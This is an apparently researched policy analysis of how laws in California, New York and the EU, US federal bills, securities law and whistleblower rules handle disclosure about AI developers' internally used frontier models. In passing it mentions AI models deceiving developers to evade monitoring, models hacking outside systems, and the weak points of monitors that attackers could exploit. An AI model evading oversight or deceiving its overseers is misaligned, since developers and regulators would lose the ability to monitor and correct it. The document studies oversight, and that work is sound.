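Developers choose whether to publish figures such as loss, but the largest must now by law report some information about models that only their staff use. California has required such reports since January 2026, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules probably cover some internal models too. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how capable an unreleased model is.

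| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers with a model above the compute threshold and revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they report | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Their safety procedures, and a detailed report on each model they place on the market |
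| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | When a model goes on the market or changes materially |
| Does the public see the reports? | No | No | Summaries at most |
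| Highest penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

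The quarterly summaries therefore describe risk, and they reveal what a model can do only indirectly. A developer could report that its safeguards keep the risk from internal use low without giving any test scores or listing its models. It has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, so what the summaries cover depends largely on which models it assesses. It can't simply stop assessing them, because SB 53 also requires it to publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages the risk from internal use.

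The public can read the framework, but not the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The highest penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including statements to the public. The ban would cover a blog post that falsely claimed no internal model could help anyone make a pathogen, but probably not one that exaggerated a model's skill at mathematics. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an honest, reasonable upper-bound claim would not break the law if it turned out to be wrong. Only the Attorney General can sue, and would have to show that the company lied or had no reasonable basis for what it said.

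California requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. But a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception may be the most likely reason for the state to get an urgent report about a model that has only been used inside the company.

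### New York's office

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the amendments brought the act close to California's law and that the Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules.

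The text published by the New York State Senate gives the department's new AI office several advantages over its Californian counterpart. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and pay the office's running costs. The office can also share developers' summaries with other government bodies. California's sharing clause mentions incident reports and employee reports, but not the summaries.

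Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and Kwon and Casper point out that it identifies developers without revealing their internal systems. But it must also contain "all the information required by the office". New York could perhaps use that clause to demand a list of every unreleased model above the compute threshold. Nobody has tested that reading, since the law is not yet in force.

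### When the EU treats a model as on the market

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and a model may meet that condition even if only staff use it. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, says that if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in serious internal use, because staff usually connect them to tools and company data, which turns them into systems.

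The same recital has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, if nobody's rights are affected. A model that only answers staff questions about holiday allowances would qualify. It is much less clear whether the exception covers a model that writes training code for the company's next product. The company could argue that the model is not essential because its engineers might have written the code themselves, while the Commission could argue that the product now depends on the model.

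The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties. Signatories send the AI Office a framework describing their safety procedures. When they place a model on the market, they also send a Model Report with detailed test results. If Recital 97 applies, a company arguably owes a Model Report on an internal model too. But Kwon and Casper expect that for internal models the AI Office will receive mainly the framework, along with reports of serious incidents.

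The Commission has stronger powers than either state. It can demand documents, require access to a model so it can run its own evaluation, and fine a company for refusing or for giving misleading answers. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

### One model, four months

Suppose a developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds every compute threshold. Staff in all three cities use the model from 1 February to 31 May 2027, and the company then retires it without releasing it. The company's quarterly summaries are due at the end of March and June.

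| Date | Inside the company | What governments learn |
|---|---|---|
| January | Training ends | The Commission already knows that a model has passed the EU threshold |
| 1 February | Staff start using the model | Nothing new |
| 31 March | Staff have used it for two months | California and New York get a summary that may cover it |
| April and May | Engineers train it on company code and let it start training runs | Nothing, if the company considers each change minor |
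| 31 May | The company retires the model | Nothing new |
| 30 June | Staff use a successor | The states get a second summary, a month after the model's retirement |

None of the three laws requires the company to tell the public about this model. California and New York require a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others.

Kwon and Casper's paper identifies three gaps in the rules, all of which appear in this example. The first is unclear scope. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so the company could decide that use by two hundred researchers is not extensive. Europe's rules might not apply if only the American offices used the model.

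The second gap is that the rules are written for products that stay the same between assessments. By May this model can do things it could not do in February, but the company decides whether the changes were large enough to require a new assessment. The third gap is that regulators depend on the company for information, so neither state would be likely to notice if the company left the model out of its assessments.

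A shorter period of use could fall entirely between two reports. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If they had started the day after a quarterly summary, the announcement would have come seven weeks before the next summary was due. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that developers instead write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Their guide sets out a single format meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU, so developers need not write a separate version of each report for each jurisdiction.

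### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

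1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that the public may never see. But the reports go to the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalty, and no agency enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves.

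A public promise of this kind constrains a company only if outsiders would find out about a breach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the accord's signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, more internal checks would not have helped much, since the warnings had already reached people who could act on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

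### Bills before Congress

No federal law overrode the state laws in early December 2026, but a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override them and make outside checks compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

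The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a company's size. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, and would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The largest, those that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records at any time. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

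Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a broad judgement rather than a measurement of capability. The bill doesn't prescribe particular tests. Each applicant for a verifier's licence has to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a Commerce Department official decides whether they are good enough. A lenient verifier could lose its licence, because the official can revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

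Applicants would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which Accenture might find difficult because of its consulting business. The rule for the yearly auditors is looser. Neither they nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay them.

The bill would give regulators more power over internal models than either state has. A violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop using a model internally after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would also count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover capable models trained with less compute.

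In return, states could no longer impose their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the targeted laws. Verifiers with access to unredacted records would probably give governments more reliable information than the quarterly summaries do, but if the new rules were late or weak, states could not use their own laws to compensate.

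An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper note that the bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which would not deter a company that never planned to release the model.

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill is still before the committees that received it on 23 July. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, though it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

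### Why investors may get better information

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public in 2026 put some of its statements about AI progress under stricter rules. Before such a sale, a company must file a registration statement (S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In an amended S-1 in November, Anthropic wrote that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

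A false statement in an S-1 is much riskier than one in a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the S-1 contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, whereas an investor who sues over a blog post normally has to prove that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care, so they have good reason to question the company's claims before it files them.

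Investors' claims can also be far larger than a state penalty. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and their price fell 10% because a statement was found to be false, buyers could sue for up to about $5 billion, which is 5,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

Forecasts are harder to sue over. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its basis that made the opinion misleading. So investors could not sue over Anthropic's sentence just because AI progress slowed in 2027. They would have a better case if they found documents showing that Anthropic had expected no such acceleration, or had already observed one. Publicly traded companies, such as Google and Meta, have extra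 protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares, although courts have often given weight to specific warnings there too.

Companies are harder to sue if they warn of every conceivable danger, so their warnings are weaker evidence of what their models can do. Basu mentions that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but taken alone, this reveals little about Anthropic's models.

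Securities law also deters exaggeration better than understatement. Shareholders usually sue after the share price falls, which seldom happens when a company turns out to have a better model than it admitted. An S-1 is therefore most useful as evidence that a model is at least as capable as the company says. But an S-1 doesn't have to list unreleased models, and not every developer has filed one. OpenAI, for example, has delayed its sale of shares.

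### Could a regulator check what it receives?

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports, but not their quarterly summaries. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, which protects trade secrets but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state's law for checking a summary's accuracy, and neither law entitles regulators to the test results behind it. The Attorney General could obtain documents in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to bring one.

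Checking the summaries properly would take a small team of very specialised people. METR used two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to investigate one question at Anthropic. If five developers each sent four summaries a year, giving every summary the same effort would take about 550 person-weeks, a year's work for roughly twelve people. New York can charge developers for its office's costs, so it could pay for such a team if it could hire one. California's law has no similar charge.

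Twelve experts would still achieve little if they could read only summaries. METR's team had interviews and internal data because Anthropic provided them voluntarily. Having no right to such material is probably a bigger obstacle for a state regulator than having too few staff. The European Commission has that right, but Kwon and Casper observe that a power to request information helps only a regulator that knows what to ask for. The notice that a model has passed the EU's compute threshold gives the Commission a place to start. For a model below the threshold, the Commission might have to wait for an incident or a tip from an employee.

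## What should be disclosed, to whom and when?

Charnock and colleagues list questions that a regulator could ask a developer about its internally deployed models. The questions cover four categories of information the developer should disclose: what the models can do, how staff use them, which safety measures apply, and how the company governs their use. The developer could safely publish some of the answers, but those that would help an attacker or a rival should go to a smaller audience or come out later.

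### Questions about capability

Charnock and colleagues first want to know how each internal model is related to the developer's public ones. A fine-tuned version of a public model probably had similar safety training, and outsiders can study the public version. They have much less information about a model from a new pretraining run. Knowing how the models are related also helps outsiders trace a fault from one generation to the next.

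Developers would also report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. They would describe in broad terms how the capabilities of their internal models differ from those of public ones, including, for example, a sudden jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer might report that its best internal model breaks into twice as many test networks as its best public one but is no better at biology, a difference that a single average score would hide.

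The other categories help outsiders judge how much harm a capable model could do. Under usage, a developer would say whether its models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Under safety measures, it would describe how it has tried to get a model past its monitors. Under governance, it would say roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

Companies may object to the full list, so Charnock and colleagues chose four questions to prioritise. Only one, about differences from public models, concerns capability. The others cover the worrying behaviours a company watches for, its safety measures, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. The capability question is a good choice because a company can answer it in two sentences without revealing its methods. But an answer without numbers is hard to check,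 whereas an evaluator can repeat a benchmark test.

Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave these questions a lower priority. Outsiders could use the answers to see whether a company was holding models back longer than it used to.

### A calendar or an event

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The same rule would apply to benchmark scores, except that a major internal update would trigger the early report. If a company made a major update 50 days after its last report, it would report then, and the next report would be due within another 90 days.

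A fixed reporting schedule is easy to enforce because a regulator can see when a report is late. Reports after major changes are more informative, but the developer decides which changes count as major. The 90-day limit restricts the damage if the developer judges this wrongly.

Maheshwari and colleagues tie their risk report to the start of internal use and want the developer to argue in it that the model is safe to deploy. The report can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, which is less work than covering every model but relies on the company to pick the right one. A model that is ordinary at most tasks could still be the company's best at hacking. Maheshwari and colleagues want indicators of insider threats to go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

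Charnock and colleagues mention a further refinement, from Delaney and others, that ties a report's length to how much capability or risk has grown since the last one. After a quarter with little growth in either, a company could mostly reaffirm its earlier argument.

### A schedule for one imagined model

A fuller disclosure schedule could inform government, evaluators and the public at four points: when training begins, when a model passes a danger threshold, when staff start using it, and when the company releases it. Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron, which turns out to be very good at breaking into computers.

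| Event in 2027 | Government gets | Evaluators get | The public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: training begins | Planned compute, forecast abilities and plans to protect the weights | A test plan, with dates for access to saved versions | Nothing yet |
| 10 May: a saved version passes the cyber threshold | The raw results and the flaws Heron found, on the same day | A version that never refuses, so they can repeat the tests | Within two weeks, a statement that an unreleased model has passed the threshold |
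| 1 June: staff use begins | A full risk report, including protections against insiders | Internal scores and monitoring records | The capability gap in hacking and in general ability, and a summary of the safeguards |
| 1 September: release | Results of any late tests | The final model, to compare with the version they tested | Detailed results, the evaluators' report and the dates of the earlier events |

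The developer tells the public nothing in March because it doesn't yet know what Heron will be able to do, and news of the training run would mainly help rivals. It could still publish a hash commitment to its forecast. If it then published the forecast itself in September, readers could see how well the developer had predicted what Heron could do.

In May, the government needs details of the flaws so that it can warn the owners of the affected software. Evaluators need access to the model to check the company's claims about it. A hospital needs only the public statement to decide to install its security updates sooner.

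If the company never releases Heron, the September row doesn't apply. Under the 90-day rule, the company would still owe a new report by 30 August and another at least every 90 days for as long as staff used the model.

### Reviews and waiting periods

A schedule like this works only if the company can't quietly move the dates. OpenAI already has two suitable moments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under the company's November policy, a model and its safeguards have to pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. After the first review, the model leaves its isolated research environment and can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages.

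Each review produces a dated decision and a file of evidence, which OpenAI could send to a government the same day with little extra work. OpenAI currently publishes test results when it releases a model, and it also has outsiders test its most capable models at that stage. An evaluator who attended the earlier review could confirm that it took place. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that could do this: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

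A model can also pass a danger threshold during the research stage, long before either review, so passing one needs its own disclosure deadline. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains the closest proposal to a checkpoint at the start of training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

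*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would fix more of these dates. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too much, but it would also leave time for disclosure. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which allows ten working days, as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. A 60-day wait would give evaluators about 43 working days, enough to write tests specific to the model.

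Amodei would also let a government agency extend the wait substantially. The agency would need the evidence before it could decide sensibly, so the company's report should be due well before the wait ends, perhaps on day 30.

The proposal leaves two gaps. Staff could use the new model for other work during the wait, so the most dangerous uses might begin before outsiders know about it. Anthropic also counts its 14 days from the end of training, which is hard to determine. The countdown to disclosure should start no later than when staff first use the model widely.

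Critics object that the wait would hardly slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) projects that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and recommends a longer period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the inadequacy of the 14-day offer almost beyond words. These objections concern the wait as a way to slow AI development. As a period for disclosure, it only has to be long enough for evaluators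 to test the model and for officials to act on what they find.

### Releasing a model to some people first

Developers have sometimes released the model itself in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, along with samples of its writing. At first it released only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

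Outsiders could test each version and measure how much better the larger ones were, which gave them some evidence of their own about the model they could not yet use. But the delay offered less protection as time passed. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own full-sized copy, three months before OpenAI released the original.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to maintainers of important software, but publicly reported the model's benchmark results and its leap in cyber ability. A restricted release like this lets some outsiders check the developer's claims. An organisation that runs the model on its own code soon learns whether the model finds real flaws, and could contradict the developer if it doesn't. These organisations aren't entirely neutral, since they depend on the developer for continued access.

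Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cyber capabilities. This protects the public from attackers, but it also means that researchers need OpenAI's approval before they can check its claims about those capabilities.

### The cryptography disclosures

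In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two cryptographic attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish both in detail because neither affected any system in use.

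Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more dangerous set of findings very differently. In a joint statement published on 5 December, they announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

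The public heard about this in a confusing order. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on Monday 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity shares jumped, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

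In Saturday's statement, the companies cleared up part of the confusion by explaining that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on the mathematics behind such encryption. A single agreed public statement on Wednesday would probably have prevented much of the alarm.

Readers can't check the central claim, since the companies named neither the models nor the affected algorithms. But it is more credible because both companies brought forward an expensive upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA, which had received the private reports, urged everyone else to upgrade too. These actions are good evidence that at least one unreleased model can do important work in cryptography. Readers can infer little about how far the models are ahead of public ones without knowing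 how much human help or computing time the discoveries took.

Because the dates are secret, outsiders also cannot judge whether "promptly" meant two days or two months. The companies could publish a hash commitment to a full account now and reveal the account once publication was safe. That would stop them from revising the account later, but would not prove that its dates were right. The government could at least confirm the day it received each report.

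### What disclosure costs

Rivals may speed up when they learn that a competitor has made a jump in capability or moved more of its computing power to internal research. Publishing only normalised figures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since news of a jump could be enough to alarm a rival. If the developer is going to release the model anyway, rivals will find out within months, so early disclosure mostly makes them react sooner. Disclosure does more harm when the developer would never have released the model, because rivals might otherwise not have found out at all.

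Thieves and attackers benefit most from details of a company's defences. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, and the monitors that catch violations, whose weak points an attacker could exploit. They suggest that developers publish only redacted or high-level accounts of such safeguards and send more sensitive details to trusted outsiders through secure channels. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so a government that asks for these details has to be able to protect them.

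Even a vague warning can help attackers by revealing that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI answered a version of this worry by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument also applies to disclosure. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third group may well find them too, and silence would then only leave defenders unprepared.

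Trade secrets are easier to protect because many lose their value quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell auditors immediately that an internal model comes from a new pretraining run, and tell the public a little later.

False reassurance is harder to deal with. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A long report can make readers think they have seen everything important. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators can later hold their written reports against them. That seems too optimistic for models that never leave the company, because nobody may ever get to compare the reports with the models. A better safeguard is for each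 report to list the models it covers and for an evaluator with access to say whether the report omits anything important.

A duty to publish may also discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to reveal. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could keep some reviews confidential to make companies more willing to cooperate. The public would lose information from those reviews, but companies might avoid running some of the tests if they had to publish the results.

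### What delay does to the information

Delaying disclosure reduces the value of a warning much faster than the value of a record. Suppose Heron is released on 1 September 2027, and six months later, on 1 March 2028, attackers can download open-weight models with the same hacking ability. Defenders who heard about that ability on 10 May 2027 would have nearly ten months to prepare. Those who heard only at release would have six months, almost 40% less.

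Capability figures also go out of date. At recent rates of progress, a 90-day-old score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 3.5 to 7 points too low, which is about as large as the likely gap between internal and public models. A quarterly report can therefore seriously understate a developer's current capabilities, even if its figures were correct when measured.

Outsiders can still use old information to check whether a company told the truth. If OpenAI and Anthropic publish their discovery dates in 2030, the dates will come too late to warn anyone, but readers will be able to check whether "promptly" was accurate. Rivals will gain little from methods that are by then several generations old. So it makes sense to publish a warning with few details early, and the details later.

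The date for later disclosure has to be fixed in advance, or a company could wait until nobody cared. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw, then publish it whether or not the repair is finished. A method of breaking internet cryptography would need a much longer deadline, because banks, governments and equipment makers would all have to replace the cryptography they use. Even then, anyone who had recorded encrypted messages before the change could use the published method to read them.

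## Can employees keep a developer's public statements truthful?

When a developer misleads the public about an unreleased model, some of its own employees usually know. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of its search engine Bing in India, months before the model's release and without the approval of OpenAI's safety board. Microsoft at first denied this. According to a letter from the lawmakers Warren and Trahan to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and journalists asked questions. People inside knew the denial was false, which outsiders could not have shown by trying a public model.

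### How likely is a lie to come out?

Suppose 50 people know that a company's statement about an internal model is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the lie has a 64% chance of being exposed. A company that would gain $100 million from a hidden lie and nothing from an exposed one will be deterred if exposure would cost it more than about $57 million. If reports become public, outsiders can also learn from their absence. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the company was lying could lower that to about 4% after a year without a report.

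The 2% figure is invented, and a company can easily reduce the chance of exposure, even unintentionally. It may have good security reasons to keep a model's details within one team, but then fewer people know enough to recognise a false statement. Fear of retaliation makes each of those people less likely to report it.

| Situation | People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure needed to deter a lie |
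|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 2% | 64% | 0.6 times the gain |
| Secrecy between teams | 10 | 2% | 18% | 4.5 times the gain |
| Fear of retaliation | 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 3.5 times the gain |
| Both | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 19 times the gain |

If most employees own shares, their decisions are also less independent, because one event, such as the company preparing to sell shares, can keep them all quiet. Suppose that nobody would report anything in half of all years, and that each person has a 4% chance of reporting in the other half. Each person's average chance is still 2%, but the chance of exposure falls from 64% to 44%.

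People may also wait for a colleague to take the risk, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each person wants the lie to come out, but reporting it themselves would harm them 40% as much as its exposure would benefit them. In the symmetric equilibrium, each reports just often enough to leave the others indifferent between reporting and waiting. With two people, each reports 60% of the time and the chance of exposure is 84%. With 50 people, each reports only 1.9% of the time and the chance of exposure is 61%. Increasing the number to 100 barely changes the chance of exposure, whereas in the simple calculation it would raise it from 64% to 87%.

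Staff are also more likely to object to a false statement than to a slanted one. When Anthropic wrote in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", employees who knew the private estimate was just below 2 had no false statement to report.

### Which disclosures does the law protect?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who make certain reports, or from using contracts to silence them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. The protection covers only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal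 with the danger.

California's older labour code protects other employees, but only when they report lawbreaking. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, lawbreaking now includes making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 bans them. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has made such a statement can report it to the authorities.

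The law's definition of a covered employee is unclear. The institute thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire contractors to test models. It also applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold. In January 2026, the institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. Covered employees at a qualifying company can also report dangers from its smaller models.

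An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This standard favours employees, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The employee's own claim for damages is probably a stronger deterrent.

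The European Commission opened a reporting channel for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive began protecting people who report such breaches from retaliation only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive also protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act on their report, or when they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

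The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill proposed in the U.S. Senate, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

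Senators introduced the whistleblower bill in May 2025. In June 2026, two of them offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Like the other bills before this Congress, the whistleblower bill will lapse in January unless it passes first.

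These rules differ most when a company has hidden an ability without breaking any law.

| What the employee knows | California | EU | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company falsely told the public that no model could help make a pathogen | Any employee can report it | Protected if the company also breached the AI Act | Protected if the company is ignoring a serious danger or broke federal law |
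| It kept quiet about a model that could attack power grids without supervision | Covered employees can report a catastrophic danger | Protected if the company breached the Act, for example by not assessing the risk | Protected if the company did not respond appropriately |
| It kept quiet about a model that greatly helps human hackers | Probably not protected, because a person directs the attack | As above | As above |
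| It kept quiet about a large advance in mathematics | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

An undisclosed ability therefore isn't reportable in itself if no law was broken. In California it must create a catastrophic danger, and in Europe it must involve a breach of the AI Act. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't catastrophic.

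Securities law fills part of the gap for listed companies, which now include Anthropic. It protects employees who report suspected fraud on investors to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission can also pay them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth over $1 million. An employee could use this law to report that the company had invented a mathematical result to sell shares, even if the lie endangered nobody.

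Federal AI legislation now seems less likely to weaken California's protections than it did in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main proposals in early December would override stronger state laws. One of them is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the original version of which would have displaced parts of SB 53.

### What companies promise their staff

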